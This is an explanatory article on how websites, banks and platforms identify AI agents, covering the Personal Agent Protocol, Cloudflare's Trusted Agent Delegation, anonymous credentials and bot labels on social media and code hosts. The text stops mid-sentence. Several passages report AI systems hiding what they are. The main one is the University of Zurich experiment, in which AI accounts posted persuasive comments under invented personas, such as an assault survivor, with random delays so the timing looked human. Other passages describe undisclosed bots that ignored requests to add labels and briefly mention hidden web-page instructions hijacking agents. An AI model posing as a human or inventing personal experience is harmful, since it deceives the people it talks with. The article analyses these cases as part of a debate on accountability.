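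The banks' security argument is serious. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do everything she can, and the session doesn't record that software was involved. If the agent sends money to the wrong person, the logs show her as the sender. Under JPMorgan's new agreement, which takes effect in January 2027, she would also be responsible, because a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does.

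But the banks have money at stake as well. Many current accounts pay around 0.1% interest, and an agent could automatically move the balance somewhere that pays 3.3% or more. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is piloting its own tool that moves customers' funds to earn more. Identifying the agent would partly address the security concern but not the loss of deposits, and it might make it easier for a bank to refuse the agents that move them.

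### What the protocol is for

On 6 October, between Amazon's block and Dimon's statement, Meta and Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", a shared standard for agents and the businesses they visit. Sierra sells AI agents for customer service. The work had probably begun before Amazon acted, because the sixteen days between the block and the announcement left very little time to recruit Walmart, Shopify and Stripe.

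The Personal Agent Protocol's website describes the current situation as all or nothing. Either a company blocks the agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can. Companies then try to detect agents, which try to avoid detection. The protocol is meant to offer options in between. A hotel, for instance, might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest has signed in, and take a booking only with the guest's approval.

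### How an agent finds a business and proves which agent it is

A participating company publishes a file at a fixed path on its domain, `/.well-known/poppy.json`. The file gives the company's name, the permissions an agent can request and the address of the sign-in service. It also gives the addresses of the services the company offers to agents, which may be APIs (interfaces built for software) or the company's own AI agent, which visiting agents can talk to. An agent that knows the company's domain can therefore find all of this information.

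The sign-in service may be on a different domain from the shop, so the agent fetches a second file from that service and checks that the file lists the shop's domain. Because each side has to name the other, a fraudulent shop can't simply point agents to another company's sign-in service and present it as its own.

The agent then has to identify itself. Help Net Security reports that Poppy uses Client ID Metadata Documents for this. The agent's name is a web address, from which the company fetches a document that describes the agent and can list its operator's public keys. The operator does not have to register with each company beforehand. As with Web Bot Auth, this links the agent to a domain, and the company decides which agents to allow.

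Once it has accepted the agent, the company issues a session token, a short-lived string that the agent presents with its later requests. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief who copied one from a log could take over the session. Poppy prevents this with a standard called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", which ties the token to a key:

1. The agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself.
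2. When it asks for a session, it sends the public key with a signature made by the private key.
3. The company puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token and signs the token, so that nobody can change the fingerprint.
4. With every later request, the agent sends the token and a newly signed statement of the request's type, address and time.
5. The company checks the signature, and checks that the key which made it matches the fingerprint in the token.

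A thief who has only the token fails at the last step, because he cannot sign a new statement without the agent's private key. He can still impersonate the agent if he breaks into its machine and takes the key as well.

The session also covers ordinary web pages. The agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, and the company sets a cookie that lets it recognise the agent on each page and apply the customer's permissions. In conversations, both sides state whether a person or an AI is speaking, so an employee who takes over has a plain label as well as a technical identifier.

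This gives a shop more information than a Web Bot Auth signature does. Under Poppy, a company can revoke one customer's access without affecting other customers' agents, which is close to what Chan and his co-authors wanted from instance identifiers. However, each session belongs to one company, so a session alone does not let two shops establish that the same copy of an agent visited both.

### Guest, read-only and write access

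An agent can begin as a guest, which is enough to check whether an item is in stock or ask about a returns policy. The customer needs to sign in only when the task involves her account. She can do this on the company's own page through OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another service. If the company allows it, the agent can instead sign in for her with credentials such as an email address and password.

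The customer then decides how much the agent may do. In draft 0.1 she could let it view her account, make changes, or both. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent site that tracks the standard, noted at the time that finer limits were still to come. With only two levels, an agent allowed to return a jacket may also be allowed to change the delivery address.

Version 1.0 allows finer divisions between permissions. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a summary for Korean developers, reproduces an example in which a company defines one permission for seeing orders, another for changing them, and a third for saved addresses. The file also marks which permissions expose personal data and which allow irreversible changes.

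Narrow permissions limit the damage if an attacker hijacks the agent, since a hidden instruction on a web page cannot make it use access it never had. They protect much less if the agent also holds the customer's password, because it could then log in through the ordinary page, outside the protocol, and do anything the customer can. Signing in on the company's own page is therefore the safer of the two methods, and it also addresses Amazon's complaint about stored credentials.

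Poppy is mainly about what a customer has allowed an agent to do on her account, whereas Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is about recognising approved agents and passing on payment details. Version 1.0 of Poppy left payments tied to a customer's approval for future work.

### Returning a jacket

The protocol's website illustrates a visit using a made-up shop, Manzanita Supply, and a made-up agent, Atlas. A customer tells Atlas that her jacket keeps out the rain but isn't warm enough, and asks it to return the jacket.

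Atlas fetches the shop's `poppy.json` and learns that Manzanita's own agent handles returns. It checks that the sign-in service lists Manzanita's domain, opens a session as a guest, and asks the shop's agent about a return and about warmer jackets. At this stage, Manzanita knows it is dealing with Atlas but not who the customer is. It doesn't need to know, because its answers would be the same for anyone.

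To go further, the shop's agent needs access to the order. Atlas sends the customer to Manzanita's sign-in page, where she enters her password, which Atlas never receives. She gives permission to view her account and make changes, since a return alters an order. The conversation continues in the same session, so Atlas does not have to explain the problem again, and the shop's agent can find the order and arrange the return.

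An agent using the customer's password could have made the same return by clicking through the shop's pages, but the shop would then have recorded it as a return by the customer. With Poppy, the shop can record that Atlas made the request, for whom and with what permission. Descope, which sells software for accepting agents this way, keeps the customer and the agent separate in every token and log entry, according to Help Net Security. If the customer later says that she never wanted to return the jacket, the shop can start by checking its record of Atlas's request.

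### From the announcement to version 1.0

The Paypers reports that Meta and Sierra's partners at the announcement included Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Decagon launched a competing standard, PACT, on the same day. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) describes PACT as an attempt to solve the same consent problem.

Sierra published draft 0.1 on 9 October and named 35 more design partners, including OpenAI and Visa. PYMNTS describes a live demonstration in which Muse used Poppy to reach the AI agent of Rocket, a mortgage company, and got a Rocket executive a preapproval letter within moments. The protocol went through four drafts in a month, according to Lane's *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (2026). Version 1.0 followed on 13 November, with 60 more partners, bringing the total to more than 100.

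The table shows where some of the companies named in this dispute stood by late November.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20 September | Blocks Muse |
| Shopify | 6 October | Founding partner; enabled Poppy for all its merchants by 13 November |
| Walmart | 6 October | Founding partner |
| OpenAI, Visa | 9 October | Design partners |
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Blocks outside agents from acting in accounts; allows read-only connectors |
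| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Blocks unauthorised agents; is developing connections that cannot move money |
| Citigroup | 16 October | Does not let outside agents log in; allows limited read-only connectors |
| Mercury | 13 November | Lets agents check balances and request transfers, subject to the account's approval rules |
| Turkish Airlines | 13 November | Lets agents look up fares and bookings; purchase within the conversation still in development |
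| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Allows agents at the customer's own risk |

Mercury, which provides business and personal banking, went furthest. It accepts requests through Poppy of the kind that JPMorgan refuses, but sends money only after a request passes the account's checks.

Fewer companies were using the protocol than had joined as partners. HealthEx (2026), which handles health records, joined on 13 November and expected only to begin testing later in the year. Sierra listed the lender Synchrony as a live example, but Park points out that the announcement itself says Synchrony is exploring what it might do.

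Most of the shops are on Shopify, which publishes the file for its merchants, so they did not have to do anything. In posts collected on Sierra's page *Bret Taylor*, the company's co-founder confirms that version 1.0 was "enabled for every merchant on Shopify" and turned on for everyone who uses Muse. According to Park's account of the release announcement, Muse looks for Poppy first on every site it visits.

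The rollout was still incomplete on 17 November. The files at three Shopify shops and at Mercury followed version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 could not have used them. "Enabled" therefore did not yet mean that any agent following the published standard could connect, although Muse may well have supported both versions, and some lag is normal four days after a release.

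### Sites that have not adopted the protocol

Muse can't open a Poppy session on a site without a `poppy.json` file. It still has the browser it launched with, so it can presumably use the pages as it did in September. A retailer can also make a separate arrangement with Meta, as the Canadian grocer Loblaw did in November when it connected its catalogue directly to Muse, but few small shops are in a position to do that.

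Some of Muse's ordinary browsing now carries a Web Bot Auth signature, though apparently only a small part. On 3 December, Profound began selling a tool that recognises Muse and other personal agents by their browsing patterns, saying that such agents can look like ordinary visitors. Profound has a commercial interest in this claim, which is about personal agents in general. Still, the claim and the small number of signatures together suggest that Muse makes at least some unlabelled visits to sites outside the protocol.

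Those sites include the ones with the most reason to want a label. Poppy identifies an agent to companies that have decided to serve agents in some form. A shop that wants to turn Muse away, as Amazon does, must first recognise it, and a file inviting agents to connect does little to help with this. The shop would need Meta to identify Muse on every request, including those to sites that will use the label to refuse it.

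## Trusted Agent Delegation and the person behind the agent

Even if Meta signed every request that Muse makes, a shop outside the Personal Agent Protocol could not tell Muse's users apart. If one user misbehaved, the shop could only block all of them or none.

To illustrate the problem, Cloudflare describes Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. In Biometric Update's retelling, two businesses have trouble with her clients but no complaint about Ezra herself. One client disputes a purchase, and the shop can't prove who authorised it because it dealt only with Ezra. A bank notices that another client is guessing passwords, but it can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three clients.

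The example comes from Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, a position paper dated 5 November 2026 by Bryan Becker, a product director there. Becker presented it with Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential. Their proposal, Trusted Agent Delegation, would let a site tell an agent's users apart without always learning who they are.

Sites that distrusted VPNs, which hide a visitor's own address, could block them and ask people to switch them off. Cloudflare argues that blocking intermediaries stops working once most traffic comes through agents. But Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, points out that the company doesn't give a figure for current agent traffic or a date when it will become the majority. Becker expects the bot share of internet traffic to rise from 51% to 99% "pretty quickly", but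 that share includes crawlers and all other bots. Agents were only 0.2% of the visitors Packer counted.

### The intermediation principle

The framework starts from Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle, under which an agent acting between a site and its user should not change their business relationship or each party's security duties. When a person sends an agent, the site should be able to recognise her, serve her and hold her accountable as if she had come herself. It should also be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable, because an agent, unlike a person, can work around the clock and do many things at once.

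This rule protects users as well as sites. If a newspaper lets people read an article without giving their names, the rule gives it no reason to demand a name from someone who sends an agent to read it. But the business relationship also includes advertising, and Cloudflare's list of 14 problems includes agents reading articles without anyone seeing an ad. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) doubts that lost advertising justifies blocking a user's agent, since the law already lets people use ad blockers. The paper would allow restrictions only against concrete harms that milder measures can't address.

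### Four levels of user identification

Sites would choose how much identification to require based on the risk of the agent's task. The table gives an example use for each level.

| Level | What the site can connect | A use it suits | What existed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing about the user; the site can judge only the agent | Reading a public page | Web Bot Auth signatures, which identify the operator |
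| Session | The requests of one running copy during one session | Comparing shoes in a shop that may need to stop a malfunctioning copy | Sessions under the Personal Agent Protocol, at companies that use it |
| Account | One user's requests across sessions | Returning goods or using a loyalty discount | Cloudflare's controls for individual logged-in accounts, in early access |
| Unique | One person's requests, even if she opens new accounts | Opening a bank account or buying from a sale limited to one ticket each | Government IDs and World ID, though Tools for Humanity had yet to add support for the framework |

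The session level is close to the instance identifiers that Chan and his co-authors proposed. A session identifier would let Ezra's bank stop the client who is guessing passwords, but he could start a new session and try again. At the account level, the operator or a third party supplies an identifier that stays the same across sessions, so the bank could keep him out until he opened another account. The unique level is meant to keep him out even if he does.

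Identifiers also let a site build a record of each user. A shop could trust a customer of ten years even when her agent's behaviour looks automated, and be wary of someone who keeps changing identifiers to avoid having a history. But honest newcomers have no history either, so a site that relies heavily on reputation will treat them with suspicion too.

The last part of the framework requires operators to act against users whom sites report for abuse, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Otherwise, a careless operator could keep giving the same abuser new identifiers. The duty also fits what people expect. In a poll of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud prevention company, 65% said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. But a shop might report a user merely for comparing prices, and an operator that acted on every report without checking could cut her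 off from an agent she uses everywhere. The duty would therefore need some form of appeal.

### What sites can use now

Cloudflare's customers can already see how many requests each personal agent makes, which pages it visits and how often it encounters errors, and can block it from particular pages. The closest thing to the framework's account level is the hashed user ID in Account Abuse Protection, a product in early access. Cloudflare computes this ID by hashing the username into a string that doesn't reveal the name and is different for each domain. A site can block one ID and still serve everyone else who uses the same agent.

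This works well against a subscriber whose agent copies a whole archive while logged in. It would not solve the bank's problem in Cloudflare's example, because someone who guesses passwords enters other people's usernames. The hashed IDs would belong to the victims, and blocking those IDs would lock the victims out. To stop the attacker, the bank needs an identifier for the person who sent the agent, which has to come from the operator or a third party.

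Most of the rest is still a plan. The coalition intends to take well-defined problems to the IETF, but Rijo reports that its members are unnamed. Neither that work nor Cloudflare's planned accountability requirement for verified operators has a timetable.

### Recording what the user authorised

With an account identifier, the shop could tell which of Ezra's clients the disputed order came from, but not whether the client had agreed to the purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which Chan co-authored, had addressed this question almost two years earlier. Its scheme lets a site verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has authorized specific actions.

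The user issues the agent a credential, a digitally signed record that describes the user, the agent, and the agent's permissions and their limits. The signature ties the credential to one of the user's digital identities, such as an email account, a work account or a stronger form of identification. The design extends OAuth, which the Personal Agent Protocol also uses, and OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in.

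South and colleagues describe an agent that books a flight. The user could paste her card number into the prompt and ask the agent to keep to a budget, but the agent might make a mistake or be manipulated by an attacker. With a credential, the booking service stores the card and enforces the spending limit itself. She could also issue separate credentials for work and private life, so that a site would refuse an agent trying to use her work documents to fill in a personal form.

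In the shoe errand, a credential might allow one purchase of up to €100. If the agent tried to spend €150, the shop could see that the order exceeded the agent's authority before accepting it. If the agent bought the wrong pair for €90, the credential would show only that the purchase was within the limit. A record of the customer approving the specific order would settle more disputes.

Becker and Tools for Humanity's product chief, Sada, doubt that narrow permissions will catch on. They observe that agents usually ask for broad permissions and get them, and that people may prefer an agent without limits to one that keeps stopping. This is a fair objection to relying on users' caution, but it is weaker where the site sets the limit. A bank, for example, can refuse any credential that allows unlimited transfers, though this only works if the agent can't log in with the customer's password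 instead.

Credentials also become harder to check when agents pass work on. If the woman's agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, the shop has to trace the third agent's authority back to her. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every site along such a chain do this. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) is developing an open standard that would connect the person, the authority she has given and the running copy of the agent that acts for her. Trusted Agent Delegation and the work of South and colleagues each focus on part of that connection.

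### How identifiers expose people

Suppose the woman's agent shows the same account identifier to a shoe shop, a pharmacy and a newspaper. The three can combine their records by matching the identifier, even if none of them has her name. Once she gives the shoe shop her delivery address, anyone with the combined records can find out who bought the medicine and read the articles. She could clear cookies from her browser, but she may have no control over an identifier that the agent's operator attaches.

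Cloudflare itself made this objection in *Anonymous credentials* (October 2025), which warned that extending Web Bot Auth from platforms to their individual users would create "an unacceptable privacy risk". The new framework reduces the risk by reserving its most persistent identifiers for high-risk actions. But each site's operator decides what counts as high risk, and many operators would like to know more about their visitors than security requires.

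Pattison and colleagues think agents should generally disclose whom they act for, but where a person could visit anonymously, her agent should only have to show that someone has authorised it. Whether an agent can do that and still be accountable depends on the technology.

### A different pseudonym for each site

The simplest protection is to give each site a different identifier for the same person. An operator could compute it by hashing that person's account number with the site's domain and a secret key. The shop would get the same string whenever she returned, and could block it, but the pharmacy would get an unrelated one. Cloudflare's hashed user IDs also differ between domains.

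Pseudonyms of this kind protect privacy much better during browsing than during buying. At checkout the woman gives both shops her email address, card and home address, any of which can link the records again. The operator can still connect all her visits, since it computes the pseudonyms. Greater privacy also makes it harder for sites to share reputation, because a fraudster banned by one shop arrives at the next with no history.

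### Anonymous credentials

Anonymous credentials let a site limit or block a user without a lasting identifier for her. Cloudflare's account begins with a simpler method, Privacy Pass, in which each user gets a fixed number of tokens, say 100 an hour, and uses one for each request. The issuer must sign the tokens without being able to recognise them later.

A blind signature makes this possible. In the version based on RSA, a widely used form of public-key cryptography, the issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by *n*, and *d* is chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number. The steps are:

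1. The user's software creates a random string and derives a number *m* from it.
2. It picks another random number *r* and sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ, which hides *m*.
3. The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns the result, which equals *m*ᵈ × *r*.
4. The software divides by *r*. This leaves *m*ᵈ, the issuer's signature on *m*.

The site checks the signature and confirms that the token hasn't been spent before. The issuer never received *m*, so it can't tell which user the token came from. But the site can't cancel an attacker's remaining tokens, so he can keep making requests until they run out.

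Newer schemes deal with this. In Anonymous Credit Tokens, the credential contains a hidden balance. The agent proves to the site that the balance is sufficient without revealing it, and the site deducts a charge and issues a new credential with the remaining balance. The site might deduct almost nothing for an ordinary request and a large amount for a suspicious one. If the site is confident it is under attack, it can refuse to issue a new credential, which shuts that user out.

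The proof splits the balance into binary digits. A balance of 12 is 1100 in binary, or 8 + 4 + 0 + 0. The agent proves that each hidden digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits add up to the hidden balance. No negative balance can be written this way, so the proof shows the site that the user has not overspent.

Anonymous Rate-limited Credentials, a second scheme, let a user visit each site a fixed number of times, and the sites can't link her visits. Cloudflare proposes combining the two schemes. A user could open a hidden balance only once at each site, so a site could shut her out without learning who she was or affecting her access elsewhere.

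This would solve the bank's problem with Ezra, because the bank could stop the client who guesses passwords and keep serving the other three. It would not help the shop with the disputed order, which needs to know who placed it. It also would not hide a user's visits from the operator of a cloud agent, because the operator's own servers make the requests.

When Cloudflare described the schemes, they also required the issuer and the site to share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only on sites behind Cloudflare. The company expects that other mathematics could remove this restriction, with added overhead. According to sysdesign-wiki, an online guide to system design, Cloudflare argued in an April 2026 post that rate limits can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability.

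### Proof of being human without a name

A proof-of-human credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing their name. Ideally, it also shows that they have only one such credential. This would help with clients who repeatedly open new accounts. Sada told Biometric Update that World ID has more than 40 million users and that Tools for Humanity has verified nearly 20 million of them in person.

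South and colleagues see a use for such credentials on sites meant for people. Instead of banning all agents, a forum could admit an agent acting for a verified person. That would prevent one person from posing as many, as long as the forum could tell when two agents had the same owner.

The credential doesn't prove that its owner approved what the agent is doing. Sada criticises CAPTCHAs because they show only that a human was present at one moment, and a credential handed to an agent has a similar weakness. People can also sell or lend their credentials. A buyer would get only one identity from each seller, which makes mass abuse more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

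The credential's privacy depends on what the site receives. A system could verify a person once and give each site a different pseudonym. But Biometric Update says the framework's unique level uses the same identifier everywhere, which would let sites link a person's activity even without a name.

Some people also object to central biometric records. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *ToIP and DIF Announce Three New Working Groups*, the First Person Project promotes an alternative that combines personhood credentials with credentials that confirm relationships between people. This would avoid a global biometric database, but fraudsters could presumably vouch for one another.

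### What the sponsors stand to gain

Both sponsors sell or promote products that the framework would make more valuable. A site that required the unique level would need a credential such as World ID. Cloudflare sells the filters that would check identifiers, decides which operators to verify, and has announced identities and wallets for agents. Fortune (2026) reports that users can assign such an identity to their agents to tell merchants who they are, or remain pseudonymous.

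The Agent Community, which promotes open standards for agents, had already criticised Cloudflare's verification programme as centralised gatekeeping that gives too little attention to whom agents act for. The new framework addresses the complaint about whom agents act for, but it could increase centralisation. If Cloudflare issues credentials as well as checking them, an operator that loses Cloudflare's approval could be cut off from many sites at once, as could all its users.

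Cloudflare has a reason not to make the requirements too strict. Becker warns that if agents that follow the rules can't get enough access, people will switch to agents that ignore the rules. That would limit how much identification sites can demand, but only while rule-breaking agents can still get in.

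## Labels on social media accounts and code contributions

Filters can check signatures, but people reading a forum or reviewing a code change need a visible label. Social media platforms attach these labels to accounts. On code hosts, the websites where programmers store software and work on it together, a label usually applies to a single change. Most of these labels depend on the operator.

### Rules for automated accounts

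Platforms had bots long before AI agents, and wrote their rules for bots that posted things like earthquake alerts and weather reports. Discord, a chat service, gives operators the least choice about labelling. It has a separate type of account for automation, which logs in with a token instead of a password. Discord forbids automating an ordinary account and may close accounts that break this rule. Bot accounts carry an "APP" tag that automated user accounts lack, according to a community guide edited by TwilightZebby, so an operator can avoid the tag only by breaking the rules.

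On X, the person who manages an automated account turns on its label. This also links the bot to the manager's own account, according to X's *About automated account labels*. X requires the label on every automated account that uses its API, and the account's bio must also state that it is a bot and who runs it. X says developers can also create a newer kind of bot account, which has no password and carries the label "Automated by @owner".

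X's *Automation rules* (2026) prohibit scripting the website, so an agent may not use X through a browser as a person would. They also require X's written approval for any bot that writes replies with AI. In a February 2026 post cited by Pattison and colleagues, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said an account would "likely be suspended" if no human was tapping on the screen. He added that X wanted to support legitimate uses of agents. For now, though, an operator who labelled a browser agent's account would be admitting a violation.

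Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the site's current labelling system in March 2026. Software built on Reddit's own developer platform gets the label "Developer Platform App", and other permitted automated accounts get "App". Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that developers can register for the label, and that Reddit also notifies accounts it has identified as automated. Reddit may ask an unregistered account that looks automated to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it gets no confirmation. Reddit also removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, and was doing so long before the announcement.

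Reddit's label can appear on an account whose comments are written by a person, so Huffman slightly overstated its meaning when he promised that anyone who sees it will "know you're interacting with a machine, not a person", as Social Media Today quotes him. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes a moderator who writes every comment herself but could receive the label because she runs a script for routine chores. Reddit would rather such people kept separate accounts. It is probably far more common for AI-written text to appear without a label. Huffman declined to set a sitewide rule on such text, so a person can paste a chatbot's answers into Reddit without being labelled, unless the community forbids it.

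Bluesky's label, introduced in March 2026, is the most voluntary of the four. Bluesky runs on an open system called the AT Protocol, whose official guide, *Build an Agent*, recommends labelling as a "best practice". The operator's program writes the word "bot" into the account's public profile record. It has to do this only once, and the label then appears on the profile and posts, according to Bluesky Directory's *Issue 70* (2026).

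| Platform | Who applies the label | Required? | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | The platform, through the type of account | Yes | "APP" tag |
| X | The account's manager; built in for the newer bot accounts | Yes, for automation through the API; X bans other automation | "Automated" on the profile and sometimes on posts |
| Reddit | The developer, by registering, or Reddit itself | Yes, for permitted automation | "App" or "Developer Platform App" |
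| Bluesky | The operator | No | Bot label on the profile and posts |

Rules about AI-generated content are separate from rules about AI agents. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found 18 platforms with policies on disclosing or labelling such content. Six of them, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, typically require disclosure only when the content looks realistic. Such a rule covers a person who uploads a realistic AI-generated video by hand, but not an agent that posts ordinary text.

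### How many automated accounts carry a label

Labelled bots are easy to count, but estimating their share of all bots is much harder because it requires finding the unlabelled ones first.

Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, also lets users label their accounts as bots. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) found that self-declared bots wrote 19.38% of the posts in its data from 50 servers. Labelling is common there, but the figure doesn't show how many bots are undeclared.

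The only estimate for Bluesky comes from astral100, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, carries the bot label and publishes essays about other bots. It reported that roughly 59% of the agents it had tracked used the label, but did not explain how it found them. Agents that disclose they are AI are easier to find, so the true share is probably lower.

A Bluesky user called surfdude29 asked several undisclosed bots to add the label, and astral100 reports what three of them did. One added it within hours. Another, Promptslinger, went on posting about 142 replies a day without it. The evidence that Promptslinger was a bot was strong, since in 58% of its 3,265 posts it had liked, followed and replied within the same second. The third, a persona with more than 5,000 followers and a contradictory life story, did not add the label either.

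One account was identified as a bot in its bio but had no label, so a reader would have understood what it was, but a filter that checks the label field would have missed it. Another account had the label but posted spam, publishing formulaic critiques of artists' work every two minutes to sell digital collectibles. Amebo, a labelled bot that answered questions at a conference, was suspended on its first day. Bluesky gave no reason, so the label may have had nothing to do with it, but operators who hear about the suspension have another reason to leave the label off.

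### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could persuade people in a real debate. The forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments, and the accounts did not disclose that they were using AI.

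*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked. It generated sixteen candidate replies to each post, and a language model compared them in a tournament. The system posted the winner after a random delay, presumably so that the timing would look human. Some replies were generic. Others were personalised using a second model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on earlier posts. A third group came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) notes that the researchers also reviewed the comments before posting them.

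The archive that moderators later released contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed classified the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some identity for the writer. The invented identities listed in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* include a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience, which the software could not have had. Only 3.9% cited formal credentials, which readers might have challenged more readily than an account of sexual assault.

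In a draft they later withdrew, the researchers reported that their accounts had persuaded people at three to six times the rate of human commenters, and that no user had raised the concern that AI was writing the comments. The first result compares replies chosen from sixteen candidates with what ordinary users wrote, so it measures the whole system and not just the model. The second matters more for labelling, because even people who enjoy picking arguments apart did not raise the concern.

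Nobody on the forum uncovered the experiment. The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the importance of the topic justified doing so, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports.

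Reddit's new label would not have exposed these accounts, because the Zurich team would have had to register them, which would have ended the experiment. Reddit's check for a human might not have stopped them either. The mildest check Reddit is considering is a passkey, which requires a physical action such as touching a sensor. PPC Land points out that a passkey can't show whether one person is behind several accounts. The Zurich team had people reading every comment, and any of them could have touched the sensor. Requiring proof that each account belonged to a different person would have been a much greater obstacle.

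### Credit lines and agent accounts on code hosts

Most programmers track their work with Git, a system that saves each set of changes as a "commit" with an author's name and a short message. A programmer offers commits to someone else's project by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default ends its commit messages with a line that credits Claude as co-author, and GitHub, the largest code host, displays Claude beside the human author. Users can change or delete this credit in the settings. GitHub's Copilot coding agent works under its own account instead. Its commits list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, so the label doesn't depend on a line that the user can switch off.

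That user can still avoid it by choosing another tool. If she runs an agent on her own computer, turns the credit line off and uploads the result herself, the commit looks like any other. Like a user agent string, the author's name is unverified text, which Git reads from a configuration file. Someone could also credit Claude for code that Claude didn't write.

Whether an agent is labelled probably depends mostly on the default. A programmer who doesn't care either way will leave the credit line on, so the agent's developer decides for her. A Bluesky operator who doesn't care will leave the account unlabelled.

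### Counting agents' code

These marks let researchers count contributions on a larger scale than anyone has managed for social media. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) collected about 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents across 61,000 projects. The study identified the agents from traces such as account names, credit lines and the names agents give to their working copies of a project. A later version of the dataset contained more than 930,000 pull requests. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar traces in about 129,000 GitHub projects and estimated that 16% to 23% had adopted coding agents.

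Counts like these miss any contribution whose author removed the traces. They also distort comparisons between agents, because an agent that leaves a permanent mark will seem more popular than an equally popular one whose users can delete the mark.

AI use can also be estimated from the code itself. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program). They estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that contributors in the United States uploaded to GitHub by the end of 2024. Subtracting labelled contributions from this estimate would not show how much code came from unlabelled agents. Claude Code and Copilot's coding agent both came out in 2025, and much of the AI-written code of 2024 must have come from chatbots and from assistants that complete a line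 as the programmer types. Neither of these acts on its own or normally adds a credit, so unlabelled AI code was already common before most coding agents existed. How much of today's unlabelled AI code comes from agents is unknown.

### Disclosure rules in open-source projects

Open-source projects have begun to write their own rules for AI-assisted code. The Linux kernel's guidance is to credit AI help with an "Assisted-by" line giving the tool and the model version. Only a human can add the separate "Signed-off-by" line, with which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. Maintainers therefore know whom to ask about a bad change, even if an agent wrote all of it.

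By contrast, Gentoo, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, banned contributions created with AI tools in April 2024. Contributors who disclose AI help may face a closer review from the kernel project, but Gentoo will reject their work. The ban therefore gives anyone determined to submit AI-written code a reason to delete the credit line. Amazon created the same incentive against disclosure when it refused to admit Comet's agent.

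Even where projects allow agents, labelling a contribution as an agent's may make maintainers less likely to accept it. Li and colleagues found that maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. Some reviewers may distrust anything credited to an AI, but the agents' code may also have been worse or harder to review. Acceptance rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

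### What disclosure costs the discloser

Experiments can separate them by varying only the label. In the best-known one, a field study by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) titled *Machines vs. Humans*, more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either a voice chatbot or a human worker, assigned at random. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it did not disclose what it was. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchases by 79.7%.

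Disclosing that the caller was a bot lost about four sales in five, even though the bot and the offer were the same. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had earlier experience with AI. Late disclosure helps the seller, but customers learn they are talking to a bot only after the conversation has already influenced them. A company that cared only about sales would stay silent where the law allows it, which EU law generally no longer does.

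The study is dated in one respect, because its customers had rarely if ever had a fluent conversation with a machine. More than a billion people now use AI, and if experience softens the reaction, the penalty in a similar call today could be much smaller. But *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in thirteen experiments that people still placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI in their work, such as a professor grading papers or a designer serving clients, than in those who disclosed nothing.

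Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. This makes silence a gamble. Let *c* be the trust lost by disclosing, *e* the larger amount lost through exposure, and *q* the chance of exposure. Staying silent costs *qe* on average, so it is the better bet whenever

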